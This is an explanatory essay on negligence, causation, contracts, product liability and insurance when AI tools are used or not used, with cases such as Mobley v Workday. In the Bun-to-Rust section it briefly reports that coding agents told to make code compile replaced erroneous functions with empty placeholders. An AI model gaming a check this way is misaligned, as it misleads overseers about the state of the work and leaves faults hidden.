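A pharmacy that switches off its chatbot avoids the chatbot's mistakes, but its customers then depend on whatever replaces it. For some tasks, using AI is itself a precaution. Suppose a hospital radiologist misses a small lung tumour, and the hospital decided a year earlier not to buy an AI tool that would probably have flagged it. The patient's lawyers could argue that the decision was careless:

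1. The law expects professionals to do what competent colleagues do, or should do.
2. At some tasks, people make fewer mistakes with an AI tool than without one.
3. The tool costs little compared with the harm it prevents.
4. At some point, therefore, working without the tool falls below the standard of care.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the UKJT, made a version of this argument to negligence lawyers two years before the Taskforce published its Statement. *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* (Vos, 2024) gives the examples of a doctor, an accountant and an employer who does not use AI that could make workers safer.

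The UKJT considers that English law can require a professional to use AI. The test, as quoted by Legal Futures, is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" should have used it in that context. The UKJT sees this as the same question that applies to any other professional tool.

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the drafters' three examples of when failing to use AI could be negligent, which are narrower than the headlines about them suggest. In the first, a radiologist fails to use a tool that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. In the second, an auditor fails to use AI to look for fraud in a set of similar transactions too large for people to review one by one. In the third, a solicitor fails to advise a client to consider using AI to search a large set of documents. The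 solicitor's duty is to raise the option, and the client decides whether to use it.

No court in England or the United States appears to have held anyone liable for failing to use AI. That is unsurprising in England, which has almost no negligence rulings on AI of any kind. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts see few established American precedents in fields like radiology, where AI is already common.

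### What competent colleagues do

*Bolam* protects an English radiologist who works without AI if a responsible body of radiologists does the same. Early claims will therefore depend on *Bolitho*, which lets a judge reject a common practice that has no logical basis.

In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence against a GP who visited a man at home several days after a head injury and did not send him back to hospital for tests. An expert supported the GP, but the court held that the small risk of a bleed in the brain was too serious to leave unchecked. A claim over failing to use AI would be similar, but the GP only had to refer the patient to an existing service, while a hospital that wants an AI tool has to choose, buy and install one.

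American courts can in principle find a failure to use AI negligent sooner, since *The T. J. Hooper* allows them to hold that a whole trade has been too slow to adopt new technology. But the radios in that case were cheap and reliable, and a claimant would have to prove that the AI tool was too.

### Where AI improves results

There is strong evidence that AI helps with some narrow medical tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which nearly 106,000 women had breast screening with AI support or with the standard double reading. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. At those rates, a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would find about 28 more cancers a year with AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra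 cancers would never have caused harm.

Results are less clear when a doctor has to work out a diagnosis from a patient's whole history. In a trial of GPT-4, a model now several generations old, doctors scored 76 per cent with access to it and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. A hospital that only gave its doctors access would have gained almost nothing, so a patient would have to make the much more demanding argument that the doctors should have deferred to the model.

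A single accuracy figure also does not show which mistakes a tool makes. Vos asked how a court could decide that using a 99 per cent accurate tool is careful but using a 95 per cent accurate one is not, and he noted that accuracy does not lie on a simple scale. For example, a tool that misses one aggressive tumour may be worse than one that wrongly flags ten harmless cysts.

### What the tool costs

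Adopting AI costs more than the licence fee. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026, *Medical Law Review*) notes that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary. Staff also need training, and false alarms lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies for healthy patients.

Some tools also save money. In the Swedish trial, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. Unlike a small clinic, a large screening service could spread the cost of compliance over hundreds of thousands of scans. DAC Beachcroft considers it an open question how the standard will develop when adoption, resources and support vary so much across a profession. A court could reasonably expect more of the large service, though a small clinic may still need to refer a patient to a provider that has the tool.

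Using AI may also weaken doctors' skills. In one study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before they started using AI, but in only 22.4 per cent of those they did without it after they had got used to it. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that AI weakened their skills, but if it did, a hospital that adopts the tool needs a plan for when it stops working.

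### Better on average

Berz argues that a doctor does not breach the duty of care merely by declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average doctor. Berz's article concerns English law and tools that analyse medical data, not chatbots. *From Optional to Obligatory*, Berz's 2024 post on Oxford Law Blogs, contains an earlier version of the argument.

According to Berz, a doctor usually doesn't know how likely an AI tool is to be wrong about a particular patient, who may differ from the people in its training data. The doctor also usually doesn't know whether the tool is better than they are, since they may be well above average.

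A tool that performs better on average can also do worse for a minority of patients. Suppose that, among 100 patients with cancer, a tool detects 90 cases and radiologists detect 80. Ten of these patients also have a rare condition, and the tool detects cancer in three of them while radiologists detect it in eight. A rule that doctors must always follow the better overall performer would lead to ten more cancers being found overall, but five fewer among patients with the rare condition.

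Berz would therefore not require doctors to use a tool unless regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which evaluates treatments and technology for the NHS) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data and limits. A doctor who did not use a tool that met these conditions would have to explain why. Acceptable reasons would be that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was outside the group it was designed for, or that the patient had refused. Unease about AI would not be enough. Berz adds that doctors could have a duty to follow a particular result only if they could also understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it.

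Berz quotes a 2019 prediction by Froomkin and colleagues that malpractice law will require the use of a machine in certain areas of diagnosis once it is "demonstrably superior to human diagnosticians".

Berz is more convincing about deferring to a tool than about using one. The article draws on cases such as *XYZ v Schering*, where the court had to decide whether contraceptive pills had caused particular women's illnesses. Averages are weak evidence of what happened to one person. But breach depends on the risk before anyone was hurt, and courts routinely judge precautions by average risk. In *Paris*, for example, the council should have provided goggles even though nobody could predict which chip of metal would hit a worker's eye.

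The argument is weaker still for a hospital, which buys a tool for all its radiologists and patients. The tool's performance across the department matters much more to that decision than how it compares with one gifted radiologist. A tool is worth using as a second reader if it catches enough of the tumours that the radiologist misses without raising too many false alarms, even if it is no better than the radiologist. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone, because the people and the systems made different mistakes.

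Requiring an explanation also seems too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A large trial in similar patients may be a better reason to act on a result than a coloured patch showing which part of the scan influenced the model.

### Two million documents

The case for a duty to consider AI is already quite strong in large lawsuits. Suppose a company has to search two million documents for the ones relevant to a dispute. Lawyers who read 50 documents an hour at £50 an hour would take 40,000 hours and cost £2 million. If software ranks the documents and lawyers read the top 100,000 and a random 10,000 of the rest, the reading costs £110,000. Even if the software costs another £200,000, the client saves almost £1.7 million. A solicitor who never mentioned this option would find it hard to justify charging for the full review.

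English courts have not made AI-assisted review compulsory. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell discuss *Gormsen v Meta* (2025), in which the Competition Appeal Tribunal left the choice of search method to the supervising solicitor. The tribunal refused to treat AI-assisted review as necessarily experimental if it supplements human review and has quality control and sign-off. It also recognised that better technology can change what counts as a reasonable and proportionate search.

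Human auditors cannot look at enough of a company's data. If 50 of a company's five million payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 has about a one in 1,000 chance of including any of them. But a claimant would have to show that the auditor needed AI, because ordinary software can already find duplicate invoices or payments to an employee's bank account. The lack of formal measurement at the largest UK audit firms would also make it harder to prove that AI would have done better.

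In most other work, the argument that failing to use AI is negligent is not yet strong enough. Cripps think that a professional is unlikely to be negligent simply because AI existed and they did not use it. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell list several good reasons not to use it, including confidentiality, the client's instructions, cost and unreliability.

### Blamed either way

A hospital that uses AI can also face complaints from patients whichever way a doctor resolves a disagreement with the tool. The patient can allege blind reliance if the doctor followed the tool and it was wrong, or point to an ignored warning if the doctor overrode it and it was right.

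American experiments suggest that jurors are more likely to blame doctors who ignore an AI's warning. Bettelheim describes a study in which mock jurors considered one radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed lung cancer. When AI had flagged the problem, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung cancer case. Fewer did when the AI had missed it too. Jurors were also less likely to blame the radiologist after seeing the AI's error rate.

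The error rate matters because courts never see the false alarms that doctors rightly dismissed. Berz gives the example of a routine mammogram in a population where 1 per cent of women have breast cancer. A test that detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women will flag about 98 women in every 1,000, and only nine of them will have cancer. A radiologist who dismissed all 98 flags would be right 89 times, but the lawsuits would come from the other nine. This would still be bad practice, because a second look takes little effort and nine women with cancer would go untreated.

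*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,202 American participants judged a doctor whose cancer patient had been harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The dose was either standard or nonstandard, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

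| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Ratings were 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was, a larger effect than the 0.29 points for giving the standard dose. All four averages were still on the reasonable side of the scale, so overriding the AI did not make the doctor look reckless. English judges decide negligence claims without a jury and may react differently. But professionals can show the same effect, as 248 German doctors also gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to the doctor who gave a non-standard dose when the AI had advised the standard one.

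No simple rule solves the hospital's problem. If it orders doctors to follow the tool, it will have trouble blaming them for the tool's mistakes. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the American Medical Association wants hospitals to be responsible when an AI product they require causes harm. If the hospital lets doctors ignore alerts without giving a reason, it loses much of the benefit it paid for and accumulates a log of warnings that nobody acted on.

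### A record that answers both complaints

A doctor's best protection is a short note, made at the time, of what they thought and why. A radiologist should read the scan and record a view before seeing the AI's result, since a note made afterwards cannot show independent judgement. If the AI's result differs from that view, the radiologist should then record the reason for the final decision.

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI result should record a reason that another radiologist can check, such as "AI flagged a 6 mm nodule in the right lung; unchanged since the 2023 scan, consistent with an old scar". A note that says only "Disagree with AI" is almost useless. A radiologist who accepts the result should likewise record the evidence that supports it. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the answer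 to the patient and why they agreed with it.

The hospital should keep the tool's output and version number with the note. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the Court of Appeal judged a worker's evidence more favourably because his employer had failed to take the noise measurements the law required. Berz thinks courts could treat missing AI records similarly, particularly if the organisation had a duty to keep them.

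Writing a note will not excuse a bad decision, and a doctor who records a poor reason gives the patient useful evidence. The hospital could require a second radiologist to look at the scan when there is a serious disagreement. Bettelheim reports that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, if they can find the time. Limiting second readings to these cases would keep the cost down.

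An organisation that decides against a tool also needs to record which tools it considered, how they performed, what they would have cost and why it declined them. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell warn against reconstructing these reasons later as a generic objection to AI. The record should include a date for reviewing the decision, because a tool that was too unreliable in 2024 may be much better by 2026.

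Over time, the notes can also provide some of the information that Berz says doctors lack. If a hospital follows up the patients whose AI alerts its radiologists dismissed, it can count how often the radiologists were right and see whether the tool does worse for particular groups. A radiologist whose dismissals nearly always prove correct has a good answer to the claim that they should have followed the tool.

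## Proving causation and dividing the loss

A radiologist's note can help show whether the doctor took reasonable care, but to recover damages the patient must also prove that better care would have changed the outcome.

Suppose a client asks a business adviser in England what a small printing company is worth. The adviser uploads the company's accounts to an AI tool, which counts the largest contract twice and values the company at £600,000. The adviser passes the figure on without checking it against the accounts. The client pays £600,000 for a company worth £450,000, discovers the mistake and sues.

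### What the client would have done

English courts normally apply the but-for test, which makes the adviser liable only for loss the client would have avoided but for the breach. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT drafters consider this test generally flexible enough for AI. The client must prove that a careful adviser would have found the double counting, and that the client would then have acted differently. The damages depend heavily on how the client would have acted.

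| With the true figure, the client would probably have | Damages |
|---|---|
| Walked away | £150,000 |
| Paid £600,000 anyway, to get the company's premises | Nothing |
| Bought anyway, but first offered £500,000, which the seller had a 40 per cent chance of accepting | £40,000 |

The last figure is a percentage of the £100,000 saving because that saving depends on what the seller would have done. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), claimants must prove that they themselves would probably have acted differently, but they can recover for a lost chance if the result also depended on someone else. The best evidence would be something the client wrote before the purchase, such as an email refusing to pay more than the company was worth.

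Some losses pass the but-for test but fall outside the adviser's responsibility. Suppose the printing company's biggest customer goes bankrupt a year later and the company's value falls to £200,000. A client who would otherwise not have bought the company is now £400,000 worse off. But under *SAAMCO* (1996), a House of Lords decision on careless property valuations, an adviser who supplied only a valuation is liable only for the consequences of that valuation being wrong. The bankruptcy would have hurt the client even if the company had been worth £600,000, so the damages stay at £150,000.

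### Reconstructing the right answer

If the adviser's breach was failing to check the accounts, causation is fairly easy to prove, because the accounts still exist and anybody can count the contracts.

Causation is harder to prove if the breach was a badly worded question or an unsuitable model, because the client must show that a better question or model would probably have produced the right value. Clyde & Co warn that patients may struggle to prove this because it can be hard to reproduce the output that appropriate use of AI would have generated. According to Mills & Reeve, the UKJT drafters expect experts to help by reviewing the prompts and testing different scenarios.

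One successful run would prove little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If experts put a properly worded question to the tool 200 times and get the right value 170 times, the client has shown an 85 per cent chance that care would have avoided the mistake. If they get it only 90 times, the chance is 45 per cent and this part of the claim fails, however careless the original question was. The experts also need to test the version of the model that made the mistake, because a test on its replacement may show only that the supplier has improved it.

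Causation also depends on how much checking the law required. Suppose the adviser's firm only had to check one valuation in twenty, chosen at random, and it checked none. A random check would have had a 5 per cent chance of catching this mistake, so the client cannot prove causation that way. The client could argue instead that earlier checks would have exposed the tool as unreliable. If the tool gets one valuation in ten wrong and the firm should already have checked 20, those checks would have had an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and the firm might then have stopped using the tool.

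### Why prompts and logs decide these disputes

Missing noise measurements counted against the employer in *Keefe*, and A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT drafters think courts could treat missing AI records the same way. Enyo Law recommends preserving audit logs, metadata, testing documents and model cards, which are developers' descriptions of what their models do and where they fail.

The printing company could use records of the prompt, the accounts the adviser uploaded, the model version, the model's answer and what anyone compared that answer with. These records could also help the adviser, for example by showing that someone did check the valuation and that the seller had falsified the accounts.

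Without the chat transcripts in *Cork v Smith*, the judge would have had much less evidence to weigh against the firm's explanation of the invented rule.

A client in England generally has six years to sue for negligence or breach of contract, and sometimes longer. If a firm's AI tool deletes conversations after 30 days, the firm will have lost the most important evidence long before many clients sue.

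### When several people contributed

The but-for test can fail when several defendants made the same mistake. *New tech old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UKJT drafters' example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other using an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold.

On those facts, the ordinary test may work well. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, each discharge was necessary for the harm. The problem is clearer with three plants. If each discharges 40 units and the harm starts at 70, any two are enough to cause it, so each plant can argue that the harm would have happened without it.

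Now suppose the client asks three advisers about the printing company and will buy it if at least two support the price. All three use the same AI tool and pass on the same false valuation. Each adviser can argue that the other two would have persuaded the client anyway.

English law addresses this through the doctrine of material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that it may be enough that each careless party materially contributed to a single harm, even if no contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to industrial disease and clinical negligence, but the UKJT sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. It may matter more with AI than it did with human advisers, because firms that use the same model can easily make the same mistakes.

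The exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) is more generous to claimants but much narrower. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers carelessly exposed them to it. Scientists could not establish which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that a claimant need only prove that an employer had materially increased the risk.

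Lawyers read the UKJT Statement differently on whether *Fairchild* could help victims of AI errors. According to Mills & Reeve, the Statement sees no reason why *Fairchild* could not apply where the but-for test is impractical. In A&O Shearman's more cautious account, the Statement notes that courts have never applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, though some people argue that they should.

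The printing company's buyer should not rely on this exception. The House of Lords relaxed the rule because nobody could have known which employer was responsible, whereas a missing chat history is a gap in the evidence in one case. Even a court that extended the exception might award only part of the loss. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer should pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed that result, but only for mesothelioma.

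### The client's share of the blame

Contributory negligence reduces damages when a claimant's carelessness contributed to their loss. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT drafters' statement that it is "never a complete defence". The reduction depends on how much the claimant was at fault and how much that fault contributed to the harm. The drafters' examples include ignoring warnings that came with an AI system and failing to step in when errors first appeared.

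Suppose the client's finance director had the printing company's accounts, thought the valuation looked high and said nothing. A judge who put the client's share of responsibility at a quarter would reduce the damages from £150,000 to £112,500. The adviser may first argue that the client was unreasonable to rely on the valuation at all, because that could defeat a claim for negligent misstatement completely.

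The defence is more likely to succeed against a business than against a consumer. Its success also depends on what the claimant knew. An adviser who never mentioned AI cannot blame the client for ignoring the tool's warnings, so advisers have a practical reason to disclose that they use it.

The rules vary more in the United States. Most states reduce the damages if the claimant was partly at fault, and many of those bar the claim completely if the claimant was mostly at fault. A few, including Virginia and North Carolina, still generally bar the claim if the claimant was at fault at all.

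### Losses that are only financial

The client can sue the adviser because they have a contract, and because the adviser took responsibility for the valuation. Without either, a negligence claim for purely financial loss usually fails.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows how arbitrary the boundary can seem. While digging up a road, contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 profit it would have made on four more batches that it could not melt during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

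The courts are mainly concerned that one careless act could otherwise lead to unlimited claims. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the published accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. Similarly, if the client showed the false valuation to a cousin who then bought a stake in the printing company, the cousin would probably have no claim against the adviser.

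The rule also protects AI developers. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a popular product. The retailer can sue the company that sold it the system if their contract allows. It will find it much harder to sue the developer of the underlying model, which has no contract with it and never promised it anything. American states have similar restrictions, with exceptions that often cover professional advice.

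### What the supplier's contract leaves with the deployer

The adviser will want the supplier of the AI tool to share the cost. According to Whittaker, the companies that build, supply and use an AI system will generally allocate liability among themselves mainly by contract. The terms may include warranties about accuracy, indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses), exclusions and caps.

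Software suppliers often disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of their output and cap their liability at a year's fees. If the adviser pays £3,000 a year for the tool and owes the client £112,500, the adviser must bear at least £109,500 under such a cap. The cap does not bind the client, who never agreed to it, but the client may have no claim against the supplier.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English supplier that deals on its own standard terms can rely on a liability cap only if the cap is reasonable. The court considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured against the loss. The Act may not help a customer whose contract is subject to foreign law.

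When a business builds an application on somebody else's model, its customers may insist that it accept liability for errors, while the model's developer refuses to accept any. A&O Shearman calls this the "squeezed middle".

The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a defendant recover part of the damages from someone else who is also liable for the same damage. This helps an NHS Trust if the developer of a diagnostic tool was negligent towards the Trust's patients. The Act probably does not help the adviser, because a supplier that owed the adviser's client no duty is not liable to that client.

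The UKJT thinks an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage updates, but thinks failing to fix a known fault would usually be riskier for the developer because it makes claims more likely and harder to defend.

A small firm will rarely persuade a large supplier to raise its liability cap. It may have more success asking for complete logs, notice before the model changes and access to the old version if a dispute begins. Those terms would help the firm prove what happened, but they would not cover the client's loss.

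### Strict liability for defective products

Some victims do not have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes producers strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software and AI systems. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

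Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so an EU client who overpaid for a printing company would still need to rely on contract or national negligence law.

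For losses it covers, the directive makes claims involving opaque systems easier to prove. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence and can presume the product defective if the producer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Producers cannot use contract terms to exclude this liability. A deployer that substantially modifies an AI product outside the original producer's control may count as a producer.

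It is less clear whether a false answer makes a chatbot defective. In a 2021 case, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. That ruling concerned the old directive, but the new one also says information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a fault in the software or just bad information.

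England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower. It also imposes strict liability for death, injury and damage to private property, but it probably does not cover pure software. Clyde & Co note that the Act may cover an AI-enabled smart fridge but is unlikely to cover a standalone AI system. The Act treats electricity as a product, but the UKJT does not think an AI system counts as electricity just because its output travels as electrical signals.

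Matthew Lavy told the Law Gazette that the consultation had raised questions about gaps in liability, including harm from an AI system deployed with reasonable care. Unless a contract or strict liability applies, the victim bears that loss. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced in July 2025 that it would review the Act's treatment of software. In July 2026, Clyde & Co expected a public consultation before the end of the year.

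### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing whether people can sue the supplier of an AI system over decisions that its customers delegated to the system. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in the federal trial court in northern California. He says he applied for at least 80 to 100 jobs with employers that he believed used Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him.

In July 2024, the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated a traditional hiring function to Workday, because its software recommended some applicants and rejected others. The court accepted that these allegations,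 if proved, could make Workday liable, but it made no finding that the software discriminated.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley then met the low bar for provisionally bringing the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Miller reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (2026) that Judge Rita Lin also allowed nationwide claims under a California discrimination law in June 2026.

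On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of them. It says each employer decides whether to switch the features on and whom to reject. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

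Workday's argument is partly about causation, and records of which applications the software processed could settle that part. The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply. Similar outcomes for the people who sued do not show that the software treated older and younger applicants alike.

The agency ruling depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, and Mobley did not need to prove negligence, so it does not create a general rule that suppliers are liable for AI errors. It also does not excuse the employers, because the court did not decide how far they would be liable for relying on Workday.

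### Claims decided or settled so far

Courts have had few opportunities to apply these rules to AI output. The clearest award for negligent reliance on a chatbot is still the C$812.02 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Mark Walters lost his claim against OpenAI, and the student in Hangzhou lost his against a chatbot provider.

Settlements leave even less guidance. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which runs AI companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence, and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either had been careless. In *Cork v Smith*, Pinsent Masons' clients also recovered their extra costs by agreement, without a negligence ruling.

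AI lawsuits in general are much more common. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found they increased by 137 per cent between 2024 and 2025. But the largest categories it reports are patents, copyright and misuse of personal information, and these cases are little help in deciding how carefully a business should check an AI valuation.

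### Who is insured

Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans usually call errors and omissions cover, normally pays when a careless adviser causes a client financial loss. Many policies do not mention AI, so they may cover the false valuation, but the firm and its insurer could easily disagree about whether they do.

With little claims data available, the Lloyd's Market Association asked underwriters in mid-2025 which AI losses worried them. The association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) reports that they gave professional indemnity the highest potential impact. In that scenario, which is almost exactly the adviser's, an AI system produces wrong advice and a client loses money.

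Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording through its subsidiary ISO, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. They remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation when these arise from generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to include any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

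These exclusions could matter to the warehouse company whose racking collapsed after a chatbot gave it the wrong load rating. They would not affect the adviser's professional indemnity policy, but an exclusion from the insurer Berkley could. Insurance Journal reports that Berkley's exclusion applies to errors and omissions policies and excludes claims over the use of AI, including a policyholder's failure to notice AI content that a third party produced. A firm that never used AI could therefore lose cover for a claim if it relied on a consultant who did.

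Nobody knew in July 2026 how many insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who acts in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt some kind of AI exclusion quickly, though she thought some would charge more for the risk instead. English solicitors have more protection than most professionals, because their regulator sets minimum terms for their compulsory insurance and permits only listed exclusions.

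Professional indemnity policies generally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out that claims can arrive long after the incident. If an adviser makes a mistake in 2026 and the client sues in 2029, an AI exclusion added in 2028 could leave the adviser without cover.

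Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an AI error costs 1,000 clients £20,000 each, and the firm's policy has a £10,000 excess and a £5 million limit for each claim. If the policy treats these as separate claims, the firm pays £10 million in excesses and the insurer pays the other £10 million. If it treats them as one claim, the insurer pays £5 million and the firm pays £15 million. The policy's wording on related claims could therefore cost the firm more than the excess or the premium.

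Insurers increasingly ask about AI before they renew a policy. One law firm owner told the Law Gazette that the renewal form included questions about the firm's policies, its risk plans and how staff were using AI. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's market, covered both AI questions for application forms and an absolute exclusion.

A firm should answer these questions according to what its staff actually do. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if a business carelessly gives an unfair picture of its risks, the insurer can reduce its payments to reflect the premium it would have charged. If an insurer charged £10,000 but would have charged £12,500 had it known that nobody checked the AI's valuations, it need pay only 80 per cent of the claim. If it would have refused to insure the firm, it can return the premium and pay nothing.

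## Fault when an AI agent acts without review

An insurer that asks whether staff check AI output assumes that somebody sees it before it takes effect. The adviser could have compared the £600,000 valuation with the printing company's accounts before sending it, and a lawyer can look up a citation before filing a brief. But an AI agent can send messages, buy goods or change files itself, and if nobody has to approve these actions, its mistakes take effect immediately.

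Suppose a letting agency in England uses an AI agent to handle repair requests for 3,000 flats. The agent reads tenants' emails, books contractors and closes requests that need no further action. A tenant writes that her boiler's flame has turned yellow and that she keeps getting headaches, both possible signs of carbon monoxide. The agent finds a routine boiler service booked for the following month, classifies the email as a duplicate and closes it. Four days later, the tenant is in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning.

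If a clerk had carelessly closed that email, the letting agency would be vicariously liable. But nobody there read it, and an employer cannot be vicariously liable for software. Leaving aside the gas safety regulations, the tenant has to show that a person was careless, most likely someone who set up the agent or should have been watching it.

### A million lines of code in 11 days

Some software companies already let AI's work take effect without anyone reading all of it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and after 11 days Sumner merged the result into Bun's main codebase, adding just over a million lines. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours to read them all.

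Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he relied mainly on other checks. At least two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. The finished program then had to pass all the tests Bun's developers already used for the old version, more than 60,000 on one type of Linux. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, so a person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed them too.

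Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral witness about Anthropic's model. Even so, his precautions would be fairly easy to defend in a negligence case. The tests were an independent check because they existed before the translation and did not depend on it. He tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. He also watched the agents work. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders, so he changed their instructions.

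The letting agency has no collection of 60,000 emails with the correct response to each. It also has less time to find mistakes. Sumner merged the code before he was confident enough to release it as a new version, whereas closing an email about carbon monoxide puts the tenant at risk immediately.

### What stable revert rates show

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that decided in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the company had roughly doubled its output of pull requests (proposed code changes). The number of people reviewing changes grew much more slowly, and the company moved much of the reviewing to AI.

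| Type of review | Share of changes before | Share of changes by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise, even though people did less review. A company could fairly cite this as evidence that a person need not review every change, but it is much weaker evidence that the changes did no harm.

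A revert happens only when somebody notices a mistake and decides to undo the change, so counting reverts misses undiscovered security holes and faults that developers repair with a new change. In their study, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but they could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. A steady share of reverted changes can also mean more mistakes when the total number of changes grows, and reverts per developer rose 1.4 times. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, but they say they cannot rule out some loss. They did not measure harm to customers or anyone else outside the company. The study also provides little evidence about code that nobody reviews, because people still looked at about two thirds of the changes.

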